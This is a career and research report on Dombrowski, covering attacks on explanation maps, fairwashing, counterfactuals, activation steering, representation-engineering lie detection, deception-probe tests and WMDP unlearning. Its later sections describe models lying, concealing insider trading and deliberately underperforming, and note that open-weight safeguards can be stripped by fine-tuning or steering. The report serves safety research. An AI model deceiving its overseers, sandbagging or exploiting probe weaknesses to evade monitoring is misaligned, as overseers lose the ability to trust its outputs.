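# Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski: career and research from TU Berlin to FAR.AI

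## Career, posts and collaborators

Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski is a machine learning researcher at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute for AI safety. Their doctorate at Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin) was on methods for finding out what a neural network's answers depend on. Since 2023 they have worked mostly on large language models, studying what dangerous things the models can do, how well the protections work, and how to detect when a model is being deceptive. The bibliographic database CSAuthors lists at least 13 papers under their name between 2017 and 2025, nearly all of them with co-authors.

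Most of the dates for Dombrowski's career come from papers. FAR.AI's profile page, *Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski*, covers the doctorate and later posts but gives no years. An affiliation on a paper shows where someone worked at the time, but not when they started or left, so this report has no firm start dates for the Berlin and FAR.AI posts.

### Aachen and Berlin

The earliest paper, *CNN Cascades for Segmenting Whole Slide Images of the Kidney* (Gadermayr, Dombrowski and colleagues, August 2017), lists Dombrowski's affiliation as the Institute of Imaging & Computer Vision at RWTH Aachen University. It gives no job title or degree for Dombrowski, and FAR.AI's profile mentions no degree before the doctorate.

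The paper is about using neural networks to find and outline glomeruli, the kidney's tiny filtering units, which researchers otherwise do by hand in microscope scans of roughly 50,000 by 40,000 pixels. A glomerulus is about 300 pixels across, so nearly all of a scan is background, which makes training difficult. A network trained only on patches containing a glomerulus learns to draw good outlines but may find glomeruli where there are none. One trained on random patches gets too few examples to outline them well. The group therefore used two networks, one to search a reduced copy of the scan for likely spots and a second to trace the outlines at high resolution. On 24 scans of mouse kidneys, the better of their two designs reached a Dice score of 0.90. (The Dice score is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the human one, divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is perfect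 agreement.) The group wanted accurate outlines and did not study why a network draws a line in one place rather than another, which is the sort of question Dombrowski took up in Berlin.

By June 2019 Dombrowski was in the Machine Learning Group at TU Berlin. Klaus-Robert Müller holds the university's chair of machine learning and co-directs BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data. According to BIFOLD, a team under Müller developed layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015. The procedure works backwards from a network's output, layer by layer, dividing the output score among the parts of the input. So Dombrowski joined a group with some history in explainable AI, the attempt to find out what a trained network bases its answers on.

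The Berlin papers are hard to follow unless you know what a classifier and its gradient are. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. It takes an image as a long list of pixel values x and returns a probability f(x)_c for each class c, such as 0.9 for cat and 0.06 for fox. The gradient of the cat probability is a list of the same length. Each entry is the rate at which that probability changes when one pixel value goes up slightly and the rest stay the same. If the entry is 3, raising the pixel value by 0.01 raises the probability by about 0.03. If the entry is 0, small changes to the pixel make no difference.

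The simplest kind of explanation map is the absolute value of the gradient, which scores each input feature, here each pixel value, by how much it mattered to the output. A radiologist can view the map as a heat map over a chest X-ray to check whether a classifier responds to the lungs or to a hospital's stamp in the corner. Researchers call the procedures that produce these maps attribution methods. Other attribution methods compute the scores differently but also give one score per input feature.

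Researchers can also use the gradient to change the image in small steps, each in the direction that raises the probability of "fox", until the classifier's answer changes. If the altered image is still realistic, it can serve as a counterfactual explanation, because a person can compare it with the original and see what the answer depended on.

Dombrowski's Berlin work is mostly about when people can rely on these two kinds of explanation. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that people can alter an image's map at will by making hardly visible changes to the image. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) dealt with counterfactuals.

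Pan Kessel is the most consistent co-author of this period, having co-written both of those papers and three more in between. In 2019 Kessel was in the same TU Berlin group, and by the time of the counterfactuals paper had moved to Prescient Design in Basel, a unit of the biotechnology company Genentech. Christopher Anders, also in the Berlin group in 2019, worked with Dombrowski on three papers about explanation maps and was first author of one of them, in 2020. Jan Gerken joined later, for the 2024 counterfactuals paper. Gerken is a mathematician in the algebra and geometry division at Chalmers University of Technology and is also at the University of Gothenburg. Gerken and Dombrowski share equal credit for the paper, which is one of the few definite details in the record about who contributed how much.

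One of the Berlin papers is about simulating turbulence rather than about explanations. A turbulent flow passes energy from large eddies to smaller and smaller ones until viscosity turns it into heat. No computer can follow the smallest eddies of a realistic flow, so a simulation needs a substitute for the energy loss they cause. Dombrowski, Müller and Müller (2022) tried to learn one in *Automated Dissipation Control for Turbulence Simulation with Shell Models*. (The second Müller is Wolf Christian Müller, a plasma astrophysicist at TU Berlin.) They used the Gledzer-Ohkitani-Yamada shell model, which greatly simplifies the flow to 22 complex numbers u, one for each size of eddy. Each size has a wavenumber k, which doubles from one size to the next smaller one.

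In the original model, viscosity drains energy through the term νk²u, with ν fixed at 10⁻⁸. The paper replaces that term with θk²u and uses the learning procedure to find θ. Earlier work had mostly trained networks to reproduce the flow of a finer simulation, whereas this paper aims to reproduce a statistical property, the −5/3 slope with which energy falls off towards small eddies in Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence.

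After each change to θ, the flow needs about one turnover of its largest eddies before its statistics reflect the change, so ideally the procedure would wait that long before adjusting θ again. But a negative θ makes the solution grow without limit, and a very large one makes the equations impractical to compute, so the procedure has to correct θ before the statistics are reliable. The authors describe their results as encouraging. The paper also shows that Dombrowski was still in the Machine Learning Group in January 2022.

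Dombrowski then completed a doctorate at TU Berlin. The German National Library lists Dombrowski (2023), *Eine geometrische Perspektive auf Erklärungen für tiefe neuronale Netze*, as a 2022 dissertation that the university published in 2023. The record gives the title in German, but the text is in English, under the title *A geometrical perspective on explanations for deep neural networks*. The record also names Müller, Alexander Binder and Wojciech Samek, without stating their roles. The 2015 paper on layer-wise relevance propagation lists all three among its authors.

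The "geometrical" in the title is fairly literal. An image with a million pixel values is a point in a million-dimensional space, and a classifier's output is a kind of landscape over that space, with the gradient as its slope. Nearly every point is visual static. Realistic images occupy a small, curved part of the space, called the data manifold, and a classifier has learned only from examples there.

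### MATS and PIBBSS

By the time the counterfactuals paper appeared online in December 2023, Dombrowski had left TU Berlin. The paper's author note lists their new affiliations as the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program in Berkeley and PIBBSS in Prague.

MATS is a fellowship programme that trains people for AI safety research by pairing them with established researchers as mentors. Dombrowski's mentor was Dan Hendrycks, who has contributed influential benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes him as executive director of the Center for AI Safety. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) supports researchers who bring ideas from the study of natural and social systems to AI safety.

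The best evidence for when this happened is a tutorial, *Implementing activation steering*, which a user named Annah posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 February 2024. According to its opening line, Annah was in the autumn 2023 cohort of MATS and was a PIBBSS affiliate in 2024. It is a fairly safe inference that Annah is Dombrowski, because the GitHub account annahdo hosts the code for both the tutorial and the counterfactuals paper, and the two programmes match Dombrowski's. The PIBBSS affiliation may have begun a little before 2024, since it appears in the author note of a paper first published in December 2023. However, the journal issued the paper's current version in April 2024, and the note may date from then.

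The tutorial is also a good introduction to activations, the one new idea needed to understand the language-model work. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. Activations are the numbers inside the model while it processes a text. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can inspect and change them.

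Annah's running example takes a model's activations at one layer for the word "Love" and subtracts its activations for "Hate". The difference is a direction that roughly stands for love as against hate. It is then added to the model's activations as the model continues the sentence "I think dogs are". In the tutorial's illustration, the sentence ends with dogs being "the absolute best", or "icky" if the difference is subtracted instead.

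In practice, two words that split into different numbers of tokens cannot be subtracted directly, because each token has its own list of numbers. One simple fix is to use only the last token of each word. A direction from a single pair of words may also reflect much besides love and hate, and averaging over many contrasting pairs can give a more meaningful direction.

According to FAR.AI's profile, Dombrowski contributed to research on representation engineering and "knowledge removal" at MATS. Representation engineering includes steering of this kind and reading concepts such as honesty from a model's activations. Knowledge removal, or unlearning, is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities. At PIBBSS, Dombrowski studied information processing in language models. Dombrowski and Guillaume Corlouer's workshop paper from the same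 year, *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs* (2024), may have come out of that affiliation, but this is a guess based on its subject and date.

### FAR.AI

Dombrowski's current title is Member of Technical Staff, according to the heading of their FAR.AI profile and the staff list, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*. The profile's text uses "Research Engineer", as does the heading of a second *Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski* page on FAR.AI's site with the same biography. The titles are compatible, since FAR.AI says in a job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, that it organises its team as Members of Technical Staff, "with significant overlap between scientist and engineer roles". Neither profile uses the title "research scientist".

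In the same advertisement, FAR.AI describes itself as one of the largest independent AI safety research institutes. Its researchers look for ways around the protections on AI models and study how the models work internally. One project used the party game Among Us, in which some players have to lie about who they are, to probe for deception. The profile lists Dombrowski's specialities as AI transparency, "mitigating the malicious use of AI models" and explainable AI, which was already her subject in Berlin.

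The last of these depends on the difference between two ways of releasing a model. Developers give their models safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, or filtering its inputs and outputs. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, outsiders can only send it text and can't remove the safeguards. People sometimes get past them with cleverly worded requests, called jailbreaks, but the developer can respond.

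Open-weight models are different because anyone can download and modify their weights, the numbers set during training. A user can leave out the filter, train the model a little further until it stops refusing, or change its activations, as in the love-and-hate example. The developer cannot recall the copies. The model's refusals may therefore be a poor guide to what it could do for a determined user, and Dombrowski's two 2025 FAR.AI papers both start from this problem. One presents a way to measure the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between an open-weight model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. The other is a case for companies to report safety tests from both before and after they apply their safeguards. A 2026 study is about lie detectors for language models.

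Their main collaborators at FAR.AI are Adam Gleave, its co-founder and chief executive; Chris Cundy, who, like Dombrowski, is a Member of Technical Staff; and Dillon Bowen, a co-author of both 2025 papers.

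## Research on explanations at TU Berlin, 2019 to 2024

### Altering the image

By 2019 other researchers had shown that a small change to an image could scramble its explanation map. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can also choose the new map. In one example, a barely visible change to an image makes its map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". In another, altering a picture of a dog gives it the same map as a picture of a cat.

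The attacker has an image x, a classifier f and a target map hᵗ, and looks for a manipulated image x′ that meets three conditions:

1. The classifier's output stays about the same: f(x′) ≈ f(x). This goes for the probabilities of all the classes, as well as for the winning class.
2. The explanation map of the new image is close to the target: h(x′) ≈ hᵗ.
3. The change x′ − x is too small for a person to notice.

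To find such an image, the group minimised a loss function, a number that gets smaller as the candidate gets closer to what the attacker wants:

L = ‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the map and the target. The second is the squared change in the classifier's output, weighted by γ. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels of x′ in small steps that lower L. The loss has no term for the third condition, so the group measured afterwards how similar the two images were.

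One technical obstacle turns out to matter for the theory too. The networks are built from the function relu(z) = max(0, z), which is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line. Its slope is constant on either side of the kink, so a tiny step usually leaves the gradient as it was, and gradient descent can't tell which way to go. The group therefore swapped relu for a rounded version during the search:

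softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus approximates relu more closely as β increases. After the search, they tested the manipulated image on the original relu network.

They ran the attack on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, using a second random image to supply each target map. They tested six attribution methods with 100 random ImageNet images each. One was the plain gradient. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from an all-zero image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative contributions while working back through the network. The other two were layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution, which combines the network's weights with learned patterns. The attack worked on all six methods without changing any image's class, and the median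 change in the output was around 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

The group's explanation concerns the gradient map. All the inputs that get the same probability for the winning class form a surface, much like a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to it. If a tiny move along the contour swings the gradient round, the contour must bend sharply there. Mathematicians measure the bending in each direction with numbers called principal curvatures. With λmax as the largest of these in absolute value, the theorem is:

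‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λmax| · d ≤ β · C · d

Here p and p₀ are two images on the same contour, h is the gradient scaled to length one, and d is the length of the shortest path between the images along the contour. C depends on the network's weights. The theorem holds for softplus networks in a region where the gradient is bounded away from zero. Because the contour can wind, d may be large even when the two images have nearly identical pixels. The bound also grows with β, so it gives no constraint for relu networks, which are the limit of infinite β.

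A function of two inputs is enough to show the effect. Take g(x, y) = relu(x) + relu(y). The points (1, 0.01) and (1.01, −0.01) are about 0.02 apart and both give 1.01, yet the gradient jumps from (1, 1) to (1, 0). At the first point y seems to matter as much as x, and at the second it seems not to matter at all. With softplus at β = 1, the second component of the gradient moves only from about 0.502 to 0.498. At β = 100 it still drops from 0.73 to 0.27. (The two points no longer give exactly the same output under softplus, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but the kink and its rounding are what it is about.)

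The remedy, which the group named β-smoothing, leaves the classifier unchanged and computes the map from a copy that uses softplus instead of ReLU, with β around one. As they lowered β, the manipulated images produced the original maps again. This also worked for layer-wise relevance propagation, which the theorem doesn't cover. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but these attacks were much less successful.

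An older method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of typically 10 to 50 noisy copies of an image and protected about as well as β-smoothing. For a network with one layer, the group proved that β-smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and a particular kind of noise. β-smoothing takes much less computation because it needs only one pass through the network, but its map describes a somewhat different function from the one that produced the decision. In the two-input example, softplus at β = 1 gives about 2.01 where relu gives 1.01.

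### Altering the classifier

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), with Dombrowski as third author, studied how a classifier's owner could use explanations to mislead others in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They considered a bank that uses a model to decide on loans and offers explanation maps as evidence of fairness. They proved that for any classifier there is another that behaves identically on all the data but has almost any explanations the bank wants.

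In their toy example, the bank scores applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is scaled to a similar size. The gradient of the score is (0.9, 0.1), so the discrimination is easy to see. The bank then adds a third input, tax, which is always 0.4 × income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decisions. But the gradient for gender, income and tax is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), so gender looks irrelevant.

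The trick works because the gradient includes how the score would change for applicants who don't exist, such as someone whose tax rose while their income stayed the same. The bank can therefore set this part of the gradient however it likes, and no test on real data will reveal it.

Images leave far more room for this because the data manifold has far fewer dimensions, d, than the pixel space, D. Training fixes the classifier's slopes only in the d directions along the manifold, which leaves the other D − d free. The group proved that for any choice of slopes in the free directions, some classifier has those slopes and agrees with the original everywhere on the manifold. If every entry of the map and the target lies between −0.5 and 0.5, each of the d fixed entries adds at most 1 to the squared error and the free entries add nothing, so the average squared error is at most d/D. For a 100-dimensional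 manifold in a space of 100,000 pixel values, that limit is 0.001.

Nobody can write down such a classifier for a real neural network, so the group trained one. The loss was much like the one from 2019, but gradient descent now adjusted the network's parameters instead of the images. They used three standard collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The target map showed the number 42. On images the networks had not trained on, the maps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single manipulated network gave misleading maps with all three gradient-based methods they tried.

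Two classifiers that agree everywhere on the manifold must also have the same slopes along it. The group therefore proposed projecting the map onto the manifold, which keeps only the part that points along it. In the loan case, the manipulated gradient (0.9, 400.1, −1000) and the original gradient (0.9, 0.1, 0) both project to the same vector, roughly (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), in which gender is again by far the largest entry.

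For images, the group first had to estimate which directions lie along the manifold. For digits and clothing, they fitted a flat sheet through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for that, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds them, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Projected maps were less noisy and much harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who trained a network specifically to manipulate them. The group acknowledged that the estimate would be difficult and take a lot of computation for collections like ImageNet. They also warned against treating the usual explanation methods as proof that a decision was fair, a warning the loan example is enough to justify.

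### Changing the training

β-smoothing and projection both repair the map and leave the network as it was. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to train networks whose maps are harder to manipulate in the first place. The journal *Pattern Recognition* published the paper in 2022.

Its theory is simpler than the earlier one and covers more cases. The Hessian of a network is the table of its second derivatives, which record how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each pixel changes. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds some number H*, then moving from one image to another along a path of length ℓ can change the gradient by at most H* · ℓ. The two images no longer need to have exactly the same output. To make maps more stable, one should therefore keep the Hessian small, and the group tried three ways of doing so:

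- **Weight decay** is a common technique that penalises large weights during training. The group proved that smaller weights give a lower ceiling on the Hessian.
- **Softplus activations** replace relu from the start of training. The slope of softplus changes by at most β/4 per unit of input, so a smaller β also lowers the ceiling.
- **Hessian minimisation** adds the size of the Hessian to the training loss. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass through the network per pixel, so the group estimated it from random vectors, at the cost of two backward passes for each.

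They tested 120 combinations of settings on CIFAR-10. The main experiments added random noise to all 10,000 test images and measured the correlation between each image's map before and after. With noise at 2.5 percent of the pixel range, an ordinary network and one trained with all three techniques compared as follows:

| Attribution method | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
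| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Pushing any of the techniques too far made the classifier less accurate, but moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability.

The correlations in the table come from random noise, so they offer less reassurance about deliberate attacks. Random noise moves an image in no particular direction, whereas the attacker in the 2019 work searched for the direction that did the most damage. The theoretical bound covers both cases, but it is only an upper limit. Still, the figure of 0.32 means that an ordinary network's gradient map can change almost beyond recognition without an attacker.

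### Counterfactual explanations

An explanation map can only highlight what is in the image. Dombrowski and colleagues illustrate this limit in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, a 2024 journal paper that grew out of the workshop paper *Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021). In their example, every circle in the training set is twice as large as every square, and a classifier has learned to tell them apart by size. An explanation map would highlight the shape whether the classifier relied on size or shape, so it would not reveal the mistake. A counterfactual explanation would reveal it by showing the square growing until the classifier labels it a circle.

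The obvious way to make a counterfactual is to follow the pixel gradient towards a target class t, with a step size η:

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ⁱ⁾ + η · ∂fₜ/∂x

This usually produces an adversarial example, an image that looks the same to a person apart from some faint noise but that the classifier puts in the new class with high confidence. It happens because of the same gap in training that made fairwashing possible. The classifier's slopes are more or less arbitrary in directions that lead off the data manifold, and nearly all directions do. The gradient follows these slopes, and a little noise is enough to reach the target class.

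The group's solution was to take the steps somewhere else. A generative model G is a network that turns a list of numbers z, the latent representation, into a realistic image G(z). One finds the z that corresponds to the original image and changes that:

z⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = z⁽ⁱ⁾ + η · ∂fₜ(G(z))/∂z

The procedure stops when the classifier is confident enough of the target class, and G(z) is then the counterfactual.

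The chain rule shows why this stays near the manifold. If J is the table of how much each pixel of G(z) responds to each number in z, a small step changes the image by about η · J · Jᵀ · ∂fₜ/∂x, which is the old pixel step with an extra factor, J · Jᵀ. Real images occupy a thin layer around the manifold, and a well-trained model must keep nearly all of its output inside that layer. A normal-sized step in z can therefore move the image a long way along the layer but hardly at all across it. As the layer gets thinner, J · Jᵀ shrinks the part of the step that points across it towards zero, which removes the noise.

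The group proved this for normalizing flows, a type of generative model that can run backwards exactly, so every image has one z and loses nothing in the conversion. They proved a similar result for autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), under the stronger assumption that the model can produce all the real data.

In a first test, the data lay on a spiral in three-dimensional space, so the group could measure exactly how far each result was from the manifold. Over 1,000 runs, the median distance was 2.34 for steps on the inputs and 0.01 for steps on z.

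They then used four collections of images. In MNIST, they turned handwritten fours into nines. The gap at the top closed into a loop, while the slant and thickness of the strokes stayed the same. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, people became blond, with changes mostly in the hair. They altered healthy chest X-rays from CheXpert to show an enlarged heart. Mall consists of video frames from a shopping centre, in which the network counted pedestrians. Raising the count made people appear at the edges of the frame, and lowering it replaced people with floor.

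The group ran no user study, although people are the natural judges of whether such changes make sense. Instead, it trained separate, simpler classifiers and checked whether these also assigned the altered images to the target class. The classifiers did so far more often for the counterfactuals than for the adversarial examples, a good sign that the changes were real features of the class. The check is weakest for the X-rays, where the separate classifier was right on only 70 percent of ordinary test images.

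Joshi and colleagues had already developed an algorithm that searches the latent space of a generative model. The Berlin group acknowledges that removing that algorithm's penalty for straying from the original image gives their own. They mainly added the proof, the use of flows and much more thorough testing. Their version was also faster than the three earlier methods they compared it with, one of which took a median of 15 minutes and failed on 62 of 500 images.

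Flows need a lot of memory for large images. GANs reached a resolution of 1024 × 1024, but they reproduce the original only approximately, and the group saw backgrounds change along with the hair. A viewer of the explanation may mistake such a flaw in the generative model for a feature the classifier uses.

### The dissertation and later criticism

The geometry in the title of the dissertation, Dombrowski (2023), connects the work on maps to the work on counterfactuals. The 2024 paper cites all three earlier ones as examples of differential geometry in explainable AI. The methods are also closely related. The fairwashing paper estimated the directions along the manifold from an autoencoder's version of J and discarded the others. The counterfactual method uses J · Jᵀ to shrink those other directions at every step. In both cases, the problem comes from giving a classifier inputs unlike any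 it was trained on.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. An attribution method that returned the same picture for every network would pass any stability test but explain nothing. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a check for this problem, proposed by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, which involves scrambling the network's weights, or training it on scrambled labels, to see whether the maps change. Some attractive-looking maps barely change, so they can't be showing what the network has learned. Later work examined why many methods that pass relevance backwards through the network fail this check. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the most stable method in the table above, also passes relevance backwards. Its maps may still be correct, but its score of 0.98 is not evidence that they are.

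The fairwashing result comes closer to answering the objection, because projection keeps the part of the map that is determined by the classifier's behaviour on real data. But a projected gradient only describes how the output responds to small changes to one image, so it can't reveal a preference for large shapes any better than the original map could.

Researchers were still working on these problems in 2025. Koenen's doctoral thesis, *From Deep Neural Network Predictions Toward Understanding* (2025), notes that many attribution methods exist but that a deeper understanding of them is still lacking. Schuster's *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) discusses the criteria for robust explanations from a philosophical perspective. Others have moved away from maps of single images. Universität Potsdam's project *Explaining 4.0*, which ran until the end of 2025, aimed for robust explanations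 of a model as a whole, which heat maps cannot provide.

The idea behind the counterfactual paper has lasted better than the maps. According to Lenkiewicz (2026), most current methods for images use generative models, which researchers turned to because they needed changes that are meaningful to people. Popular choices include diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, and GANs.

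## The move to language models, 2023 and 2024

Dombrowski's Berlin papers had a handful of authors each, but the two MATS papers were large collaborations. *Representation Engineering* by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) has 21 authors, with Dombrowski tenth. *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) has 57, and the conference version by Li and colleagues has 46. Dombrowski is eighth in both versions, and the 57-author version lists Dombrowski as one of five "third co-authors", after two first and three second co-authors. Both papers give Dombrowski's affiliation as the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks, the center's director, is the last author of both.

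MATS's pages on the papers by Zou and colleagues and Li and colleagues list "Annah Dombrowski" as a participant in the programme. That removes most of the doubt about who wrote the steering tutorial under the name Annah. Dombrowski wrote the third paper of this period, a study of lying, with one co-author, Corlouer.

### Reading and changing concepts

Much research on the insides of neural networks traces individual neurons and the connections between them. In representation engineering, Zou and colleagues look at a whole layer's activations at once. They first find a pattern that stands for a concept, which they call reading, and then strengthen or weaken it to change the model's behaviour, which they call control. For honesty, reading takes three steps:

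1. The model processes the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest.
2. At each token of the statement, the researchers record the activations of a layer under both instructions.
3. They subtract the dishonest activations from the honest ones and look for the direction that the differences share. This direction is the reading vector, v.

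Suppose a layer had only two activations. One statement gives (3, 1) under the honest instruction and (1, 1.2) under the dishonest one. Another gives (4, 5) and (2.1, 4.9). The second activation varies a lot between the statements, perhaps because they are about different things, but it hardly changes with the instruction. Subtracting the dishonest activations from the honest ones gives (2, −0.2) and (1.9, 0.1), so the honesty direction is close to (1, 0).

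Real layers have thousands of activations, and the group finds the direction with principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. The analysis first subtracts the average, which would remove whatever the differences have in common, so the group reverses the sign of every second difference. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. To score a new text, one multiplies each activation by the matching entry of v and adds the results.

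On examples the group had held back, the honesty vector was over 90 percent accurate at identifying whether the model had instructions to be honest or dishonest. The group built a lie detector by adding up the scores from the middle 20 layers at each token. In one story, a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook must report a grade of D−. The model first answered truthfully. When the group added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model answered B+, and the detector responded more strongly. But the detector also responded when the model only discussed what might happen if the student lied. The group left a full evaluation to later research.

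Another experiment concerned truthfulness, meaning whether a statement is correct. It used TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32 percent correct with the standard method, which takes the answer the model rates most likely. When the group instead chose answers by their score along a truthfulness direction, the average was 57 to 61 percent, depending on which examples were used to find the direction.

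The results show that the activations contain information about the correct answer that the standard method misses. Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often knowingly give false answers, but the results don't quite establish this, because a model can contain such information without believing one thing and saying another. Asking the models to rate how truthful each answer was also closed part of the gap, giving 47 percent.

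For control, the group added the honesty vector to the activations or subtracted it, as in the love-and-hate example. After a subtraction, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain placed the highest mountain in the United States. The group also tried to make models more honest on TruthfulQA, with these results in percent:

| Method | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B |
|---|---|---|
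| No change | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Trained adapter | 42.3 | 47.5 |

A reading vector shifts the model's activations in the same direction for every question. A contrast vector is computed separately for each question by running the model twice, once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, and taking the difference in activations. Contrast vectors work much better but take more than three times as much computation. The adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to produce a similar shift, and it adds almost no computation when the model runs.

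Control also tests the results of reading, because a direction can predict a concept without much influence on the model's behaviour. The group compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, which is roughly how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard way of training a classifier, gave the most accurate direction, but strengthening or weakening it had little or no effect on what the model wrote.

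The following comparison with Berlin is an interpretation, not Dombrowski's own account. In both periods, Dombrowski studied the inside of networks and used geometry. The counterfactual method changed an image's latent representation instead of its pixels, much as steering changes activations instead of the prompt. The purpose changed most. An explanation map helps a person understand one decision about one image, whereas researchers can use a reading vector to monitor a concept across everything a model writes and to alter the model's behaviour.

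Zou and colleagues discuss explanation maps, which they call saliency maps. They note that other researchers had questioned the maps' reliability, and that the maps give limited insight into a network's internal representations. Three of Dombrowski's Berlin papers were about unreliable maps, but none is among the four papers that Zou and colleagues cite on this point.

The division into reading and control has lasted. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) still describes the field in those terms.

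### Later tests of deception detectors

A model told to lie may work differently internally from one that lies to achieve a goal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a probe, a simple classifier of a model's activations. They trained it on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions from the representation engineering work, and it did very well at detecting models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on tests.

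In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found much less consistent results. They trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on ten collections of honest and deceptive responses. They measured performance by AUC, the area under the curve that plots a detector's hits against its false alarms. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

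The probe's average score was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a collection in which the model had explicit instructions to lie, but only 0.374 on one in which the model was under pressure to misstate facts it knew. The latter score is worse than guessing, because the probe rated the honest response as more deceptive in about 63 percent of pairs.

One example suggests why. When the model had to choose between telling the truth and protecting a company's interests, it told the truth, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have been responding to the model departing from what its role required. They also describe a 2024 investigation in which Levy found that classifiers based on Zou and colleagues' work were better at separating factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction, than at separating truth from lies.

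Natarajan and colleagues got better results with more specific prompts. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment and exaggeration. With the best pair for each collection, the average rose to 0.797 and the lowest result rose from 0.374 to 0.697. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the group tried every probe on each collection and reported the best result. Someone monitoring a model in use wouldn't know in advance which probe to choose.

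Probes that the group trained on part of a collection and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. Such probes may partly learn the quirks of a collection. Still, the activations evidently contain a strong signal, but it is hard to find one that carries over to new situations. The honesty vector was over 90 percent accurate under much easier conditions, because the held-out examples had the same kind of instructions as those that produced the vector.

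### Measuring and removing dangerous knowledge

The other MATS paper is about the knowledge stored in a model. Its benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. In an earlier announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the number of questions is 4,157 and the unlearning method is called CUT instead of RMU.

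The name includes the word "proxy" because the questions cover material close to the most dangerous knowledge (earlier steps, neighbouring topics or single components). A public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would spread it. A model that scores poorly probably lacks the knowledge to help someone build a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know many separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

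Li and colleagues had some evidence that the proxy works. During development they removed 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and later used them as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small language model, scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is reassuring for biology, but the check covered only one model and one of the three subjects.

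Their unlearning method is called RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It trains the model on two collections of text, one about the hazardous subjects and one of ordinary Wikipedia articles. For a token t, let M(t) be the activations of the model in training at a chosen layer, and M₀(t) those of an untouched copy. The loss has two terms:

L_forget = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the hazardous text

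L_retain = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the ordinary text

The total is L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets the balance between the two terms. u is a random direction, fixed throughout training, and c sets how large the activations should become. The first term drives the activations for all hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. Training changes only three layers, and the later layers then process the activations they receive poorly.

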